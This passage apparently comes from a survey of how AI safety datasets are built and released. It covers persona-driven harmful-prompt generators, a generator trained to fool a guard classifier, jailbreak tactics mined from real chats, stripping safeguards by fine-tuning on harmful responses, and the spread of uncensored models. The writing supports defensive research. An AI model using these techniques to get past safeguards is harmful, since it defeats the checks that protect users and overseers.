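*DACE*'s 100% coverage is measured against a borrowed risk list from which Yu and colleagues removed sexual content and the abuse of code interpreters. Their grid also describes only single messages. When they tested one of the trained target models with attacks spread over several messages, 79% of the harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 95% before training.

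An ordinary aligned model refused too often to serve as the starting generator, so Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also an aligned model.

### Personas

A generator can also produce more varied text by writing in the voices of many different people. Lee and colleagues had models post harmful comments in real Reddit threads. GPT-4o invented a profile for each commenter, with an age, job and interests, drawing on a list of 30,472 Reddit communities. The system randomly paired each profile with a way of causing trouble, such as bringing up a sensitive subject to shock people.

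Three models wrote 3,000 comments each, with and without personas. GPT-4o's comments were harmful 83% of the time without personas and 97% with them. A second experiment used categories of abuse instead of trolling strategies. In that experiment, GPT-4o did far worse without personas, and Lee and colleagues describe it as prone to refusal. Its comments used 152 different words without personas, compared with 2,152 with them.

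Yet the version with 152 different words scored as more varied on a common measure, the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words. The ratio was 0.367 without personas and 0.056 with them. These figures imply a total of only about 410 words without personas, compared with about 38,000 with them, which means that few usable comments can have survived in the version without personas. Short texts get high ratios because they have little room to repeat words. A generator that refuses nearly everything can therefore look varied, so a diversity score should be reported with the number of prompts.

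Personas made an aligned model more willing and more varied without retraining. It isn't clear how much the profiles contributed, because the model also received a harmful strategy with examples, which the plain version lacked. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their short, fixed list of strategies may miss new ones, and that aligned models may hold back from the most aggressive abuse. As with *ToxiLab*, the results may not carry over to requests that people send to a chatbot.

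Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) use personas to write requests in *AutoRed*. They argue that methods which rewrite existing harmful prompts always stay close to the originals, so they give the generator only a description of a person and ask for a harmful request from that person's point of view. They chose Mistral Large 2 as the generator because it follows instructions well and has weaker safety training. A second model predicts how many of six small target models each request would succeed against, and low-scoring requests are sent back for rewriting.

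The 820 requests with the top score drew harmful responses from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time, while four older sets of harmful questions drew them 3% of the time or less from both models. The evidence that these requests are varied is weaker than the evidence that they work. It includes a t-SNE map on which they sit apart from older prompts, but requests can differ from older prompts without covering more harms. *AutoRed* has no list of harms that its requests must cover. It also keeps only the requests that should defeat all six targets, and this kind of selection for success narrowed Gopher's questions.

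### A generator trained against a classifier

Guard models have the same shortage of edge cases. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a guard model called DuoGuard together with a generator that searches for its mistakes. The generator was an uncensored, multilingual Dolphin model, but it still produced some refusals, which the researchers had to filter out.

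The seed data is about two million labelled texts, 81% in English. For each text, the generator writes eight new versions in a chosen language, using one set of instructions for safe texts and another for unsafe ones. Each version keeps its seed's label. The guard model then classifies the versions. Those it misclassifies join its training data, and the generator trains to prefer them over the ones the guard model classified correctly. Then the cycle repeats.

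In mathematical terms, the guard model tries to make the following quantity small, and the generator tries to make it large:

E[−log p(y | x)] − β × KL(generator ‖ starting generator)

x is a generated text, y is its inherited label, p is the probability that the guard model gives to that label, and E is the average over the generator's output. −log p is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so the generator's reward is larger for texts that the guard model gets badly wrong. KL measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

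For a fixed guard model, the best possible generator multiplies each text's original probability by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two texts were originally equally likely, and the harder one has p = 0.9 and the easier one p = 0.5, then with β = 1 the harder text becomes 1.8 times as likely as the easier one. Deng and colleagues set β to 0.01, which would make it more than 10²⁵ times as likely. A β that small gives almost no protection against the kind of collapse in Gopher's questions. In practice, each round of training was too short and gentle to get near that extreme.

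The paper also proves that the two models converge to a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither can improve on its own. The proof's conditions can hold only if β is above 8, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models that the researchers trained, and the evidence for DuoGuard is its test results.

Those are good on average. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, on six English tests for DuoGuard and for a version of Llama Guard 16 times its size.

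| Test | DuoGuard (0.5 billion parameters) | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard did worse than the larger model on XSTest, the one test built around borderline prompts. Two of its wins were on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training portions were among its seeds. The generated data seems to have helped most with languages other than English. In the first round, only 13% of it was in English, and the largest gains were in Spanish and German. So the results are better evidence that the method covers neglected languages than that it covers edge cases. Deng and colleagues also didn't try an aligned generator, so it's unclear whether they needed an uncensored one.

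The inherited labels can also reward the generator for removing harm. Suppose a seed is unsafe but the generator's new version is harmless, and the guard model correctly gives it only a 5% chance of being unsafe. Because the inherited label is "unsafe", this counts as a mistake, and the generator receives a reward of 3.0. It receives only 0.5 for a version that is still harmful and that the guard model rates 60% likely to be unsafe. The guard model, in turn, learns from these labels to call harmless text unsafe. The generator is more likely to remove the harm because it is instructed to write new prompts that are "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation".

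Some of the seed labels were doubtful. BeaverTails labels questions together with their answers, and the researchers treated a question as unsafe if any of its labels was unsafe. A harmless question with one bad answer could therefore become an unsafe seed.

Deng and colleagues did guard against labels that no longer fit. They had the original Dolphin model rate each new version's harm from 1 to 5, and kept versions of unsafe seeds only if they scored at least 3 and versions of safe seeds only if they scored 2 or less. They also dropped versions whose length differed from the seed's by more than 200 characters. But the generator started from the same model that did the rating, a weakness S-Eval's judge shares. *OR-Bench* avoids this problem by ignoring the seed's label and having three other models judge each rewrite. A cheaper check would be to have people label a sample of the texts that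 DuoGuard got "wrong", because the bad labels will be concentrated there.

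## Do realism and edge-case coverage conflict?

A dataset that mirrors real use seems bound to miss edge cases, and a dataset full of edge cases seems bound to look nothing like real use. The argument behind this impression has four premises:

- The budget is fixed, so every prompt about a rare harm takes the place of one about a common harm.
- Rare cases are rare in real use, so a realistic dataset contains very few of them.
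- Pushing a generator towards rare cases makes its prompts less lifelike.
- One dataset has to serve every purpose.

Edge cases are rare by definition, and arithmetic shows how much that matters. Whether pushing generators toward edge cases makes their prompts less realistic depends on how the generators behave, so only experiments can settle it. The budget limit is real but often less strict than it appears, and researchers can always use separate datasets for realism and edge cases instead of one.

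### What a realistic sample leaves out

Suppose that one prompt in every 100,000 concerns a particular harm, and a researcher draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use. The chance that none of them concerns the harm is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.905, so the sample has only about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one example. Raising that to 95% would take about 300,000 prompts, and the researcher would need 10 million to expect 100 examples.

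Whatever generator is used, a dataset whose frequencies match real use will contain almost nothing about rare harms. But prompts can be realistic in ways other than frequency. A prompt that appears once in 100,000 still has a real user's wording and a real motive. If a researcher collected 100 such prompts, every one would be genuine, even though the set's frequencies would be very unrealistic.

Writing test prompts takes very little of the budget compared with checking them. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 20,000 candidate prompts for each category of harm on the paper's list. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said it was impossible to have human evaluators at every step, or even just at the last one.

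Some datasets also waste prompts. Replacing some of the many restatements in BeaverTails with prompts about missing harms would improve coverage, and it would reduce realism only if users really do repeat those requests that often. Dataset builders don't have to choose between realism and coverage until they have replaced such wasted prompts.

### One model, two failure rates

Suppose that common prompts make up 99.9% of use and a model gives a harmful response to 1% of them. Rare prompts make up the other 0.1%, and the model fails on 40% of those. A dataset with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of

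(1% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 20.5%

Weighting each kind by its share of real use gives

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% ≈ 1.04%

The weighted rate is the right one for forecasting. In a million real prompts, the developer should expect about 10,400 harmful responses, 400 of them to rare prompts. But the weighted rate is a poor guide to progress on rare harms. If the developer cut the failure rate on rare prompts from 40% to 10%, the weighted rate would fall only from 1.04% to 1.01%, while the equal-mix rate would fall from 20.5% to 5.5%. The equal-mix rate is better for spotting a change or comparing two models, but it doesn't measure how often users get harmful responses.

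Neither figure reflects how bad the failures are. If a failure on a rare prompt does 100 times as much damage as one on a common prompt, those 400 responses account for about 80% of the total damage. It makes more sense to publish the 1% and the 40% separately, so that readers can weight them to suit their purpose.

Researchers seldom know the weights. Even the companies that hold the conversations have to sort them first, and small sorting errors can greatly distort the estimate of a small weight. A classifier that caught every rare prompt but also flagged 0.1% of the common ones would report about 2,000 rare prompts in a million, when the true number is 1,000. The weights also change. One interviewee called representativeness "kind of a moving target", because new exploits and risks keep appearing. People who find a disguise that works will use it again and tell others, so a model's failures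 can make a kind of prompt more common.

The weights from one service also don't carry over to another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested guard models that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They set two versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat's conversations. On Claude's own traffic, one version refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The refusal rate on WildChat was therefore 1.4 times the rate on Claude's traffic for one version and 2.6 times for the other, even though both collections consist of real conversations.

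### Does the push towards rare cases cost realism?

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct measurements. They argue that test prompts should cover many categories of harm, vary in meaning, come in several languages, make sense to a human reader and reflect what real users type. They expect these goals to conflict when the amount of computing is fixed, and they measure how much they do.

Their generator was Gemma 3, an aligned model, which worked from written descriptions of 14 categories of harm. A category counted as covered if more than 10% of its prompts drew harmful responses from the target model. They measured diversity by counting the distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts in each category. To measure realism of wording, which they call fidelity, they trained a small model on real users' prompts and divided its perplexity on real prompts by its perplexity on generated ones.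 A score of 0.5 means the generated prompts had twice the perplexity of real ones.

| Generator | Categories covered (of 14) | Distinct topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untuned, pushed towards users' wording | 8 | 176 | 0.498 |
| Untuned, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 | 225 | 0.474 |
| Tuned for success | 13 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Tuned for success, with near-repeats removed from the training data | 12 | 346 | 0.436 |
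| Tuned for success, variety and fidelity | 12 | 321 | 0.506 |

Realism and edge-case coverage do conflict to some extent. Pushing the untuned generator towards users' wording raised its fidelity, but it then covered one fewer category and about 20 fewer topics. Increasing variety, however, barely affected fidelity. Telling the generator to avoid earlier topics left fidelity unchanged, and so did removing near-repeats from the training data, which nearly doubled the number of topics. Fidelity did fall when the researchers tuned the generator for success. The same kind of tuning led to Gopher's questions about being invisible.

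The generator tuned for all three goals beat the untuned one on every measure, so the untuned generator had plenty of room to improve on all of them at once. It is less certain that the tuned generator learned to write like a user. The small model that scored fidelity had also picked the training examples, so the generator may instead have learned to write text that this model scores highly.

These results also provide little evidence about rare harms, because 14 broad categories can't show whether a prompt concerns something that one user in 100,000 asks about. Fidelity scores of this kind create part of the conflict. Perplexity is low for typical text, so a generator that repeated one ordinary sentence would score well, while a genuine message full of specialist jargon would score badly because few users write that way. A researcher who filters out high-perplexity prompts will tend to discard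 realistic edge cases first.

### Who supplies the edge cases?

The interviewee who mixed the two sources used models for breadth and people for nuance. This reverses the division one might expect, in which people write the realistic, everyday prompts and models fill in the rare ones. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues credit the combination with producing a dataset that included rare cases. This is one practitioner's account, and nobody counted the rare cases that each source supplied.

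The two views are compatible if there is more than one kind of rarity. A model can cover the rare harms on a list, while people add details that no list mentions, such as a local law, a slang term or an odd motive. One interviewee chose 22 categories before collecting any attacks, while another read users' attempts and then grouped them into six types. According to the study, a list drawn up in advance may miss unexpected harms, and grouping afterwards depends on the researcher's judgement.

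The interviews also suggest that part of the conflict is over the meaning of "representative". One dataset builder considered his data representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy. A statistician would mean that the proportions match real use, which is close to the opposite of making sure every category is included. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, so their datasets may lack harms that only a chemist or a lawyer would think of, whichever source they used.

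Real conversations contain many unusual prompts. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) searched WildChat and another large public collection for attempts to get round a model's safety training, made by users who had not been asked to attack anything. The researchers took the conversations that a moderation service had flagged, sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the 16,854 that drew harmful responses. People read about 200 of these and described 35 ways of disguising a request. GPT-4 then searched the rest for those tactics and for new ones. After the researchers merged tactics with similar definitions, 5,688 remained.

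The real prompts contained an average of 6.3 tactics each, compared with 1.8 in a sample from Anthropic's crowd-worker dataset. This comparison overstates how many tactics real users typically combine, because the researchers had already dropped the prompts that failed to fool a model. Still, it shows that a prompt can be both genuine and unusual. Searching for such prompts produces a set that no longer reflects how often they occur in real use, but it preserves their original wording and motive.

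### Is a harder dataset a better one?

GPT-4o responded safely to 98.85% of AdvBench's English prompts but to only 52.00% of S-Eval's. Much of that gap could come from S-Eval's filter, which dropped prompts that its screening models handled safely, so the lower score doesn't show that S-Eval is the better test.

Yuan and colleagues make a stronger case with the spread of the scores. They tested 17 models from 2023 and 2024 in English. Scores ranged from 34.2% to 87.6% on S-Eval, while 13 of the 17 models scored above 94% on AdvBench. When scores are that close, a few prompts decide the order. GPT-4o was safer than GPT-4-Turbo by seven prompts out of 520 on AdvBench, but less safe by 80 out of 1,000 on S-Eval.

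A test should also rank models in an order that agrees with some independent test, because a wide spread of scores could come from measuring something else, such as how willingly models gossip about celebrities. The same study scored the models on 1,000 human-written prompts from Anthropic's crowd-worker dataset, and their order was nearly the same as on S-Eval. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.94 between S-Eval and the Anthropic prompts and 0.75 between S-Eval and AdvBench. GPT-4o ranks 13th on S-Eval, 12th on the Anthropic prompts and joint fifth on AdvBench.

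S-Eval's ranking therefore looks sound, at least according to the one judge that scored all the tests. But the models ranked almost identically on prompts that crowd workers wrote in 2022, where GPT-4o scored 80.4% instead of the 52% it scored on S-Eval. S-Eval's extra difficulty made the gaps between models wider and easier to measure, but it revealed much less about which models were safer.

### Evidence from training

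*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested whether training on a mixture of ordinary and unusual prompts produces a safer model than training on either alone. It used WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 direct harmful requests and as many direct harmless ones that resembled them. GPT-4 and Mixtral then disguised requests of both kinds, applying two to seven of the real users' tactics to each harmful one. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model on general instructions plus different parts of the dataset.

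| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests gave little protection against disguised ones. After training on disguised requests, a fifth of the direct ones still worked, so a dataset made up entirely of difficult, elaborate prompts would have left the model open to somebody who simply asked. Without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. The full mixture came close to the best result in every column, so the parts didn't interfere with each other.

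The disguised test requests came from the same process as the training data, so they were easier to resist than a new kind of attack would be. Both kinds of prompt also helped against an older collection of disguised requests written by people, of which 66% succeeded without any safety data, 44% after training on direct requests alone, and 14% after training on the full mixture.

Unusual examples can also make a classifier worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the first version of Anthropic's guard models on generated data. They had a helpful-only model write prompts and responses for each entry in a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. They also had a helpful-only model invent new attacks, and added those that drew harmful text from a target model to the training data. Many of these attacks hadn't obtained an answer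 to the original question. Training on such loosely relevant attacks hurt the classifier's performance, which the researchers attribute to noise. Training on every attack that had counted as successful also made it refuse too many harmless prompts.

They fixed this by comparing each response with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question and keeping the attack only if the two shared enough information. The surviving attacks and a similar number of harmless questions on the same subjects generally made up less than 2% of the training data. The researchers left them out of a later version because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics. A dataset builder who measured coverage by counting unusual prompts would have scored every one of these additions as a gain. DuoGuard's inherited labels carry the same risk, since the most unusual examples are also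 the most likely to be mislabeled.

Unusual harmless examples helped much more. Sharma and colleagues trained one version of the classifier on a general pool of harmless text and another on the same pool plus harmless prompts generated from the constitution, such as questions about school chemistry. Adding the generated prompts improved the classifier's ability to catch attacks by more than 40%. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it wouldn't block too many ordinary users. The borderline examples taught the classifier to recognise harmless chemistry, which the general text hadn't, so it could use a stricter threshold for everything else.

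*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) also shows the drawbacks of pushing a generator too far, although it studies generated responses rather than prompts. Activation steering adjusts a model's internal signals while it writes, so that its text shows more of a chosen trait. The researchers steered a model towards toxicity, flattery of the user, invented facts, and answers that contradict a source document. They then trained classifiers on the steered text and tested those classifiers on unsteered examples.

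Stronger steering generally produced more of the trait, but the text became less coherent and the set of responses less varied. The best settings produced better classifiers than ordinary prompting for three of the four traits. The exception was toxicity, the trait closest to the subject of most safety datasets, where no setting beat prompting. Across all four traits, only 41 of the 136 settings did. For flattery and for contradicting a source, settings that produced the trait more strongly tended to give worse classifiers, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.57.

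Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing a setting by a combined score for the trait, coherence and diversity. With their best measure of diversity, this score correlated with classifier quality at 0.43 for flattery and 0.27 for contradicting a source. Coherence alone correlated more strongly for contradicting a source, at 0.60. These results support giving diversity some weight but not maximising it, and each correlation comes from only 28 settings.

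### Separate parts, weights and real seeds

The simplest remedy is to use different datasets for different purposes. Hu and colleagues match coverage to finding new risks, diversity to safety training, and fidelity to estimating how often a product will fail with real users. A developer can estimate the failure rate with a realistic sample, search for new risks with a separate stress test, and report a score for each.

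Anthropic's work on guard models shows why both scores are necessary. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten target questions in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. The prototype did extremely well on that test, but it also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A guard model that blocked nothing would have scored well on refusals and badly on attacks. The improved version blocked more than 95% of a new set of attacks and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations.

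Even that low figure hides an edge case, because few users are chemists and their trouble barely affects an average over all traffic. The improved version blocked an extra 3.4% of WildChat conversations about chemistry, and it blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions. The realistic part of a test therefore needs a breakdown by type of user or subject, and the stress test needs harmless rare prompts as well as harmful ones.

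Cunningham and colleagues scored the successor in the same two ways. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The lower rate could be due to luck, because at the old rate attackers would have found only three or four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Serious weaknesses are also rare, so even a very large stress test measures them poorly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers, but leave that for future work.

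Where the weights are known, one dataset can come close to serving both purposes. For the model that fails on 1% of common prompts and 40% of rare ones, a purely realistic sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about ten rare prompts. The sample would measure the overall failure rate to within about 0.20 percentage points, but if the model failed on four of the ten rare prompts, its true failure rate on rare prompts could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

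If the researcher instead uses 9,000 common prompts and 1,000 rare ones, and weights the results by real use, the margin of error on the overall rate grows only from 0.20 to 0.21 points, while the margin on the rare prompts shrinks to about 3 points.

But weighting can correct only the frequencies. If the generator's rare prompts are cruder than the ones real users send, the 40% is wrong, and weighting can't fix it. The calculation also depends on knowing the 0.1%. If rare prompts were really 1% of use, the overall rate would be 1.39% instead of 1.04%. When the weight is this uncertain, a researcher can give the overall rate for a low and a high guess, which is more honest than giving a single figure.

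Seeding, or building generated prompts around real ones, addresses the problem that weighting leaves. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* compared its seeded prompts with those of PAIR, an earlier method in which a model repeatedly revises its own attacks. Against one target model, Vicuna, the seeded prompts were more varied, with 55 different tactics to PAIR's 27, and more naturally worded, with a lower perplexity (8.65 against 9.42).

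The gain in realism is less certain than it looks, because Vicuna, a chat model, also calculated the perplexity. A low score means that the prompt is predictable to a chat model, but a user may not write that way. Attacks on the same request varied more than PAIR's, but the average similarity across the whole collection was nearly the same, at 0.527 and 0.530. Both methods started from the same list of harmful requests, so disguising those requests in new ways didn't add new harms.

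WildJailbreak's prompts are also only partly real. The tactics came from users, but GPT-4 generated the requests, and the researchers combined tactics at random, so nobody may have tried many of the combinations. Using whole prompts as seeds would preserve more of the original wording and motive, as it did when uncensored models reworded posts from 4chan. The dataset would then stay closer to what users had already asked. To cover harms that no user has raised yet, researchers still need a list of harms and a generator that will write about all of them.

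## What can go wrong when the prompts, the responses or the generator are released

A team that builds a safety dataset has up to four things it could publish. It has the prompts and often the harmful responses to them. If it tuned its own generator, it also has the generator's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Finally, it has the pipeline, meaning the code, instructions and lists of harms that produced everything else. All four are useful to criminals as well as to other researchers.

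### What each release gives a person with bad intent

Releasing the generator's weights gives people more than releasing its prompts or responses. They can produce as many prompts as they like, and a model that never refuses will usually answer harmful questions as well as write them. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or see what anybody does with them. The danger still depends on how capable the model is. A helpful-only version of a leading company's best model would be far more useful to a criminal than S-Eval's generator, which started as a 14-billion-parameter chat model from 2023.

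Harmful responses are the second-riskiest thing to release. People can use a correct answer to a dangerous question as it is, and a large set of such answers can also serve as training data. Many responses are probably useless, because judges usually check whether a model complied and seldom check whether its instructions would work. But the collections can be large. *C-SafeQA* contains 37,660 prompts with responses from four Chinese models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* put 55 harmful questions to each of 84 uncensored models and planned to publish the results as a benchmark. About 69% of the responses, or some 3,200, contained no refusal.

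Grading notes can reveal as much as responses do, because the more precisely they describe a successful response, the closer they come to an answer. *GuidedBench*, a test of ways to get round a model's safety training, pairs each of its 200 questions with a description of what a successful response should contain.

The pipeline comes third. Running it requires a model and some skill, but it can produce new attacks after developers have blocked the old ones. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, combining real users' disguises succeeded on 80% of 159 harmful requests to a 2023 version of GPT-4, after about nine attempts each.

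Releasing only the prompts helps a malicious user less than releasing the responses or the generator, because a prompt such as "How do I pick a lock?" doesn't include the answer. A disguised prompt is more useful to that user because the disguise may also work for other requests, but it becomes less useful as developers train on it. Translation prompts are also riskier to release, because they contain the harmful passage to be translated.

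### Four ways a release can do harm

A public set of disguised prompts saves an attacker the work of inventing them. S-Eval alone contains 200,000, although they use only ten techniques, all already known. The company behind a hosted chatbot can train its model on published attacks and block most of them, but a business that runs an old open model on its own computers stays exposed until it replaces the model.

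The second risk is that people can use datasets that pair prompts with harmful responses to train the safeguards out of other models. Kumar (2024), in *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, used a published set of safe and unsafe answers to weaken an open model's safeguards. Refusal training mostly needs safe responses, so a team can often leave the harmful ones out. Guard models that screen responses are an exception, because these classifiers have to learn from unsafe examples.

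Publishing a test can also make it less useful. Suppose a model responds safely to 80% of harmful prompts in general, and its developer trains it on half of a public test until it handles all of those prompts safely. It will then score 90% on the full test, but the extra ten points won't carry over to new prompts. This can happen by accident, because dataset builders copy prompts from one another and developers may pick up a test while collecting text from the web. SALAD-Bench, for example, took prompts from eight public datasets. In 2024, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* described many safety benchmarks as contaminated, meaning that models had seen them in training, or saturated, meaning that they had become too easy to separate the models.

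Published prompts can also distort results in the other direction. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) measured how often uncensored models comply with unsafe requests, and avoided AdvBench and similar tests in case people had used those prompts to remove the models' refusals. A model tuned on AdvBench might comply with its prompts more readily than with new requests.

The last risk is to the people who read the material. Sokhansanj, working alone, labelled 300 responses from a collection that includes depictions of violence and encouragement of self-harm. Uncensored generators probably make this work more upsetting, because they don't tone anything down. For its 2022 red-teaming project, Anthropic warned crowd workers about upsetting content and told them to stay within their own tolerance. Workers can agree to such terms before they start, but a published file can also reach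 people who don't know what it contains and haven't agreed to read it.

Some of the material may also be illegal to possess. British law makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and Canada's law on child sexual abuse material covers some works that are only text. A dataset that a university publishes lawfully in one country could therefore be illegal for a reader in another to possess.

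### Does a release add much risk?

Researchers who publish harmful prompts often argue that the marginal risk is small, meaning that a release adds little harm beyond what would have happened without it. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* makes this case for its own data, judging the added risk "far outweighed" by faster progress in safety research. The full argument has three premises: prompts contain little dangerous knowledge, uncensored models are already public, and defenders gain more from a release than attackers do.

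The first premise holds for most direct requests. It is weaker for disguised prompts, because they show how to get past a safeguard, and it fails for prompts that contain a harmful passage. It is not a reason to release responses or weights. A team can test the premise on its own data by asking a specialist to read a sample and mark anything that would save a criminal time.

The second premise is easier to check, because several groups have counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates the original models from copies that other people compressed to run on ordinary computers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counts only models made with one technique for removing refusals, of which there were about 600 in 2024. The newest figure,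 from Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), covers models whose tags advertise that they have no safeguards.

| Source | Period | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | to about March 2025 | 11,598 | about 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | to September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models | not counted |
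| Michigan Public | May 2026 | over 6,000, one technique only | not counted |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 with certain tags | not counted |

These figures don't form a trend, because each source counts something different. The 179 million comes from multiplying an average of 15,461 downloads per model by the number of models. It greatly overestimates demand for uncensored models because the study counts any model without proper safeguards. Its ten most downloaded models include seven ordinary releases (GPT-J and models from the Mistral and GPT-Neo families), which together account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total.

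Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is closer to what a reader would want to know, but the search terms behind it included "roleplay", which many ordinary models also use, and about a tenth of the models had no download figures. It also counts downloads rather than users, and one person who sets up a model on three rented computers may download it three times. For comparison, a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

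Producers released about 89 original models a month until an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The exact counts are uncertain because 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort the search results and never checked its decisions against a person's, but the increase is large enough that it would remain even if a good many of those decisions were wrong.

Uncensored models largely work as described. The 20 that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Some recent ones are also capable. Stokel-Walker cites an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

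Removing a model after release is difficult. According to 10a Labs, people make an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, in other accounts and sometimes on other websites, so removing the original leaves the copies in place. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, which suggests Hugging Face could reduce the supply by acting against a few accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from the site. 10a Labs says copies of that account's models remain elsewhere, but gives no count made after the account disappeared.

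The second premise is therefore true, and it supports releasing another generator of ordinary ability, but it gives less support to releasing attack prompts. A person with an uncensored model doesn't need a disguised prompt, because the model will answer a plain one. Disguised prompts are useful against models that still refuse, including the most capable ones, which people can't download. Michigan Public cites an estimate that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. A published attack that works on one of those closed models gives people access to capabilities that the uncensored models on Hugging Face don't yet have.

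The premise also leaves out how much effort a person will make. Alan Woodward, a security researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. Similarly, keeping a prompt dataset private does little to hinder a skilled attacker, but someone with no skill may give up without it.

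On the third premise, the training results for WildJailbreak show that defenders can gain. When Kumar trained a model only on the safe answers from the published set, its rate of unsafe responses to 320 harmful requests fell from 59% to 7%.

Attackers also have an advantage, because they need only one success. Suppose a company trains its chatbot on 1,000 published attacks until each works only 0.5% of the time. An attacker who tries all of them once should expect about five successes, and has a 99% chance of at least one, unless the company notices and closes the account first. The company is still much safer, but the published list remains useful to the attacker.

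The known cases of misuse involve models rather than datasets. Michigan Public reports a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects built on or recommending uncensored models, and GPT-5 classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. 30% of the projects use the Dolphin family, which safety researchers have used as generators. Neither source traces any harm to a published safety dataset, but this is weak evidence that such datasets are safe, since a criminal who copied a prompt from one would leave no sign of where it came from.

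### The case for publishing

Other researchers can't repeat an experiment without its prompts. Even the same list of harms and the same generator would produce different prompts on a second run, and a difference of a few points between two models' scores could easily come from the change in prompts.

Publication also lets outsiders check the labels. Sokhansanj published all the prompts, the responses and the 300 hand-made labels, having used the labels to choose a judge from five candidate models. The candidates' agreement with the human labels ranged from 68% to 99.7% when they judged only whether a response complied. GPT-5, the model chosen, also matched 99.3% of the labels when there were six categories. That agreement is surprisingly close for a task with so many borderline cases, and only one person wrote the labels. Because the responses are public, a second person can label them without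 seeing the first set.

Outsiders can also download S-Eval's prompts and count how many near-duplicates got past its filter.

Open release matters most to people who have no generator and depend on existing datasets. Large companies can make their own datasets and seldom share them. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* notes that developers of leading models had kept their safety training data private even when they published the models' weights. If smaller groups also keep their data private, users of open models will have little data for making those models safer, while people who remove safeguards continue to share their own material. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports finding 398 public datasets of toxic content.

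### What projects have actually released

| Dataset | What is public | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | All 220,000 prompts and a judge model | Non-commercial licence |
| WildJailbreak | About 262,000 prompts with responses, plus the pipeline's code | Planned in 2024: a content warning, and access only for researchers who justify their need |
| Anthropic's 2022 red-team data | 38,961 attacks, with the model's replies | No application needed |
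| AILuminate | A practice set and a small demonstration set | Official test prompts hidden |
| *C-SafeQA* | 37,660 prompts with responses | The owners must approve each request |
| *GuidedBench* | 200 questions with grading notes | Users log in and state their planned use |

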